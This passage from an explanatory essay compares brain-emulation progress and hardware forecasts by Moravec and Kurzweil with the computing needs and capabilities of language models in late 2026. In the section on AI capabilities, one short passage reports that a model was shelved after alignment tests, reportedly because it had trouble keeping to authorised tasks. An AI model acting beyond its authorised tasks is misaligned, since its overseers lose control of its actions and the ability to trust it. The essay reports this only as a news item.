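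The maps also leave out much of what a simulation needs, including, according to Mineault, the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. After the male fly's map came out, programmers published videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine did not use the fly's own wiring all the way from sensation to movement. The maker of the demonstration mentioned in his title said it was overtrained on a single music track and did not work on others. Other programmers had added a flexible learning program on top of the wiring, and this program could do the task without much help from the wiring.

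The startup Eon Systems has made a stronger claim. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company connected a model of over 125,000 fly neurons to a virtual body, which produced several behaviours. Eon based the brain model on Shiu's published work. At the time of the report it had not released the new connection to the body, so outsiders could not check how much of the behaviour came from the brain model.

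Mice are much further behind. The largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, out of about 500 in the whole brain. In 2023, the American National Institutes of Health began a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Also in 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse map would take up to 17 years and that checking alone would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* now describes a possible route that would take about five years and cost $100 million. It depends on swelling the tissue so that cheaper microscopes can image it, giving each neuron its own colour code, and using AI for most of the checking. Nobody has yet combined these methods on a whole mouse brain.

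A human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Schons estimates that scanning a human brain at the necessary resolution would produce a billion terabytes of images. Running the level 4 model would take only 8,000 terabytes, and LineShine already has about 13,000.

### What limits brain emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory and the connections between processors have replaced processing power as the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains. They consider a shortage of data an even more fundamental limit. Researchers need to know both how neurons connect and how they behave, but rarely have both kinds of data from the same animal.

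The best single-cell recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in a young zebrafish, 50% in the roundworm, 2% in a mouse and practically none in a human. A brain implant with 1,024 electrodes picks up perhaps 300 to 1,200 of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data neural recordings can collect per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. The speed of the fastest supercomputer has grown more than 2,000-fold over about the same period. Schons expects that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever.

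One way round this is to train an AI system to predict a neuron's activity from its structure. A 2021 study provides some evidence that this could work, since it found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength. But the only suitable dataset from a mammal covers one cubic millimetre and cost about $100 million. Schons calls the general idea speculative and unproven.

Sandberg warned in 2014 about this order of events, with hardware ready first and neuroscience last. If somebody learned tomorrow how to emulate a brain at level 4, Colossus 2 would have enough raw computing power for about 2,900 emulations at the published threshold, or 290 at the corrected one. If emulation requires level 6, hardware is still a limit too.

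Current forecasts for brain emulation range from a few years for a mouse to decades for a human. Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse within two years. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) describes a coarse model of the mouse brain as feasible within five years and puts a working digital twin of the human brain twenty years away, in about 2046, which is earlier than the median of 2064 in Sandberg's simulation. The five-year mouse forecast is a good early test because it can be checked long before the human one.

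### The computing power of current AI

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it performs about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for every parameter it uses:

**running compute = 2 × active parameters × tokens per second**

Many models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released for anyone to download in July 2025, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. At 50 tokens per second, more than ten times as fast as people talk, it needs:

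**2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × 50 = 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s**

K2's 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s is about 300 times less than Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain, and 30 times less than Moravec's. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) ranks a newer Moonshot model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, first among downloadable models in December 2026. Even if it uses ten times as many parameters per token as K2, it would need 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at the same speed. A model would need ten trillion active parameters to use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at that speed.

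The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate each new token to a long text, which can add a lot. Companies also run many copies of a model on one hard problem, and 300 copies of K2 would use about as much computation as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. The comparison also does not show that 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s could do everything a brain does, since the model handles text and has no body to control.

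Memory limits running K2 more than arithmetic speed does, as with brain simulations. The $999 graphics card has enough raw speed for about 140 copies of K2 but only 16 gigabytes of memory, and the model's parameters take up about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each.

### What AI could do by late 2026

AI systems now do some kinds of expert work better than the experts. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve a basic logic problem. A computer checked the proof, and other researchers posted simpler versions within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's AI found its own refutation that month without human help on the central idea. In November, mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

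Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) tested an AI system and generalist doctors on simulated cases in which both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude translated a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days.

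AI is weaker where nobody can quickly check whether an answer is right. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's own AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, so people still led most of it. It can also be hard to trust the models to work independently. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it did too badly in alignment tests, which check whether a system behaves as its developers intend. Reuters cited a report that the model had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

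Physical work lags too. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November after several of them drove into a closed construction zone, a mistake most drivers would avoid. But Waymo's own analysis found that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. It is hard to name a year in which AI reached human level because the systems are far above it on some tasks and below it on others that most adults can do.

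### Did software follow hardware?

Moravec's best example of hardware determining the pace of AI progress was chess, in which programs went from beginner to world champion in forty years. He credited a few good ideas, but mainly a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. Language models support his general point, because they also needed computation that was unaffordable a few decades ago.

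However, the amount of computation that he and Kurzweil estimated was not what held AI back. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer of November 2000, ran at 4.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s and had 6 terabytes of memory. On paper, it could have run Kimi K2 at 50 tokens per second, but nobody could have trained the model at the time, even with the right algorithm. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or 3 × 10²⁴ operations in total. That would have taken ASCI White about 19,000 years and Roadrunner 92 years. Colossus 2 could do it in about 17 minutes at its peak 8-bit speed.

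The computing power needed to run the model therefore existed about 25 years before the model did. A forecaster in 1990 who knew exactly how much computing power the model would need to run, and who extrapolated the hardware trend perfectly, would still have been badly wrong about when the model would appear. The computation needed for training would have been a much better guide, though researchers also had to invent the methods and collect the text.

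Brain emulation researchers could use the same improvements in computers as AI developers. Cheap computation was necessary in both fields but not sufficient. AI developers also had a method for turning computation into software, and they got the data from the internet. Emulation researchers lack the measurements of real brains they need, and faster computers cannot produce these by themselves.

Funding may also explain part of the difference. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years, less than a quarter of what Colossus 2 alone had cost by August 2026. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The record therefore does not show how quickly emulation would have followed the hardware with as much funding as AI received.

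Kurzweil could still be right about 2029, but mostly by a different route than he predicted. He mainly expected the software's design to come from brain scans, whereas language models learned from text. His budget was also far too small to train such a model. Running at its peak 8-bit speed, the $999 graphics card would take about 210 years to train Kimi K2. Companies instead spent billions of dollars, which forecasts based on a $1,000 computer had ruled out.

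Moravec and Kurzweil were right that AI would improve greatly once computation was cheap, at a time when many researchers thought theory was the only obstacle. Their estimates of the brain's computing power contributed little to that success, because they would have predicted the same general trend with a threshold a hundred times higher or lower. The date depended on training budgets that neither had forecast.

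### Forecasts in late 2026

Many forecasters now expect AI to match the best experts around the end of the decade or sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecast dates much earlier. Its authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence, which is unrelated to the brain, is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company.

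Recent experience gives some reason to take seriously forecasts that human-level AI will arrive soon. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short test, and Todd mostly scored predictions about revenue and benchmark results, which are easier to measure than the ability to replace a researcher.

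Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly than its capabilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they agree that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and argue that how fast people and organisations change will matter more than how fast the technology does.

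These two positions disagree mainly about how far AI's success on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks, and less about what AI can do in 2026. The AI Futures Project's dates can be right only if that success carries over within about a year. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, AI could pass Kurzweil's Turing test by 2029 and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs without supervision.
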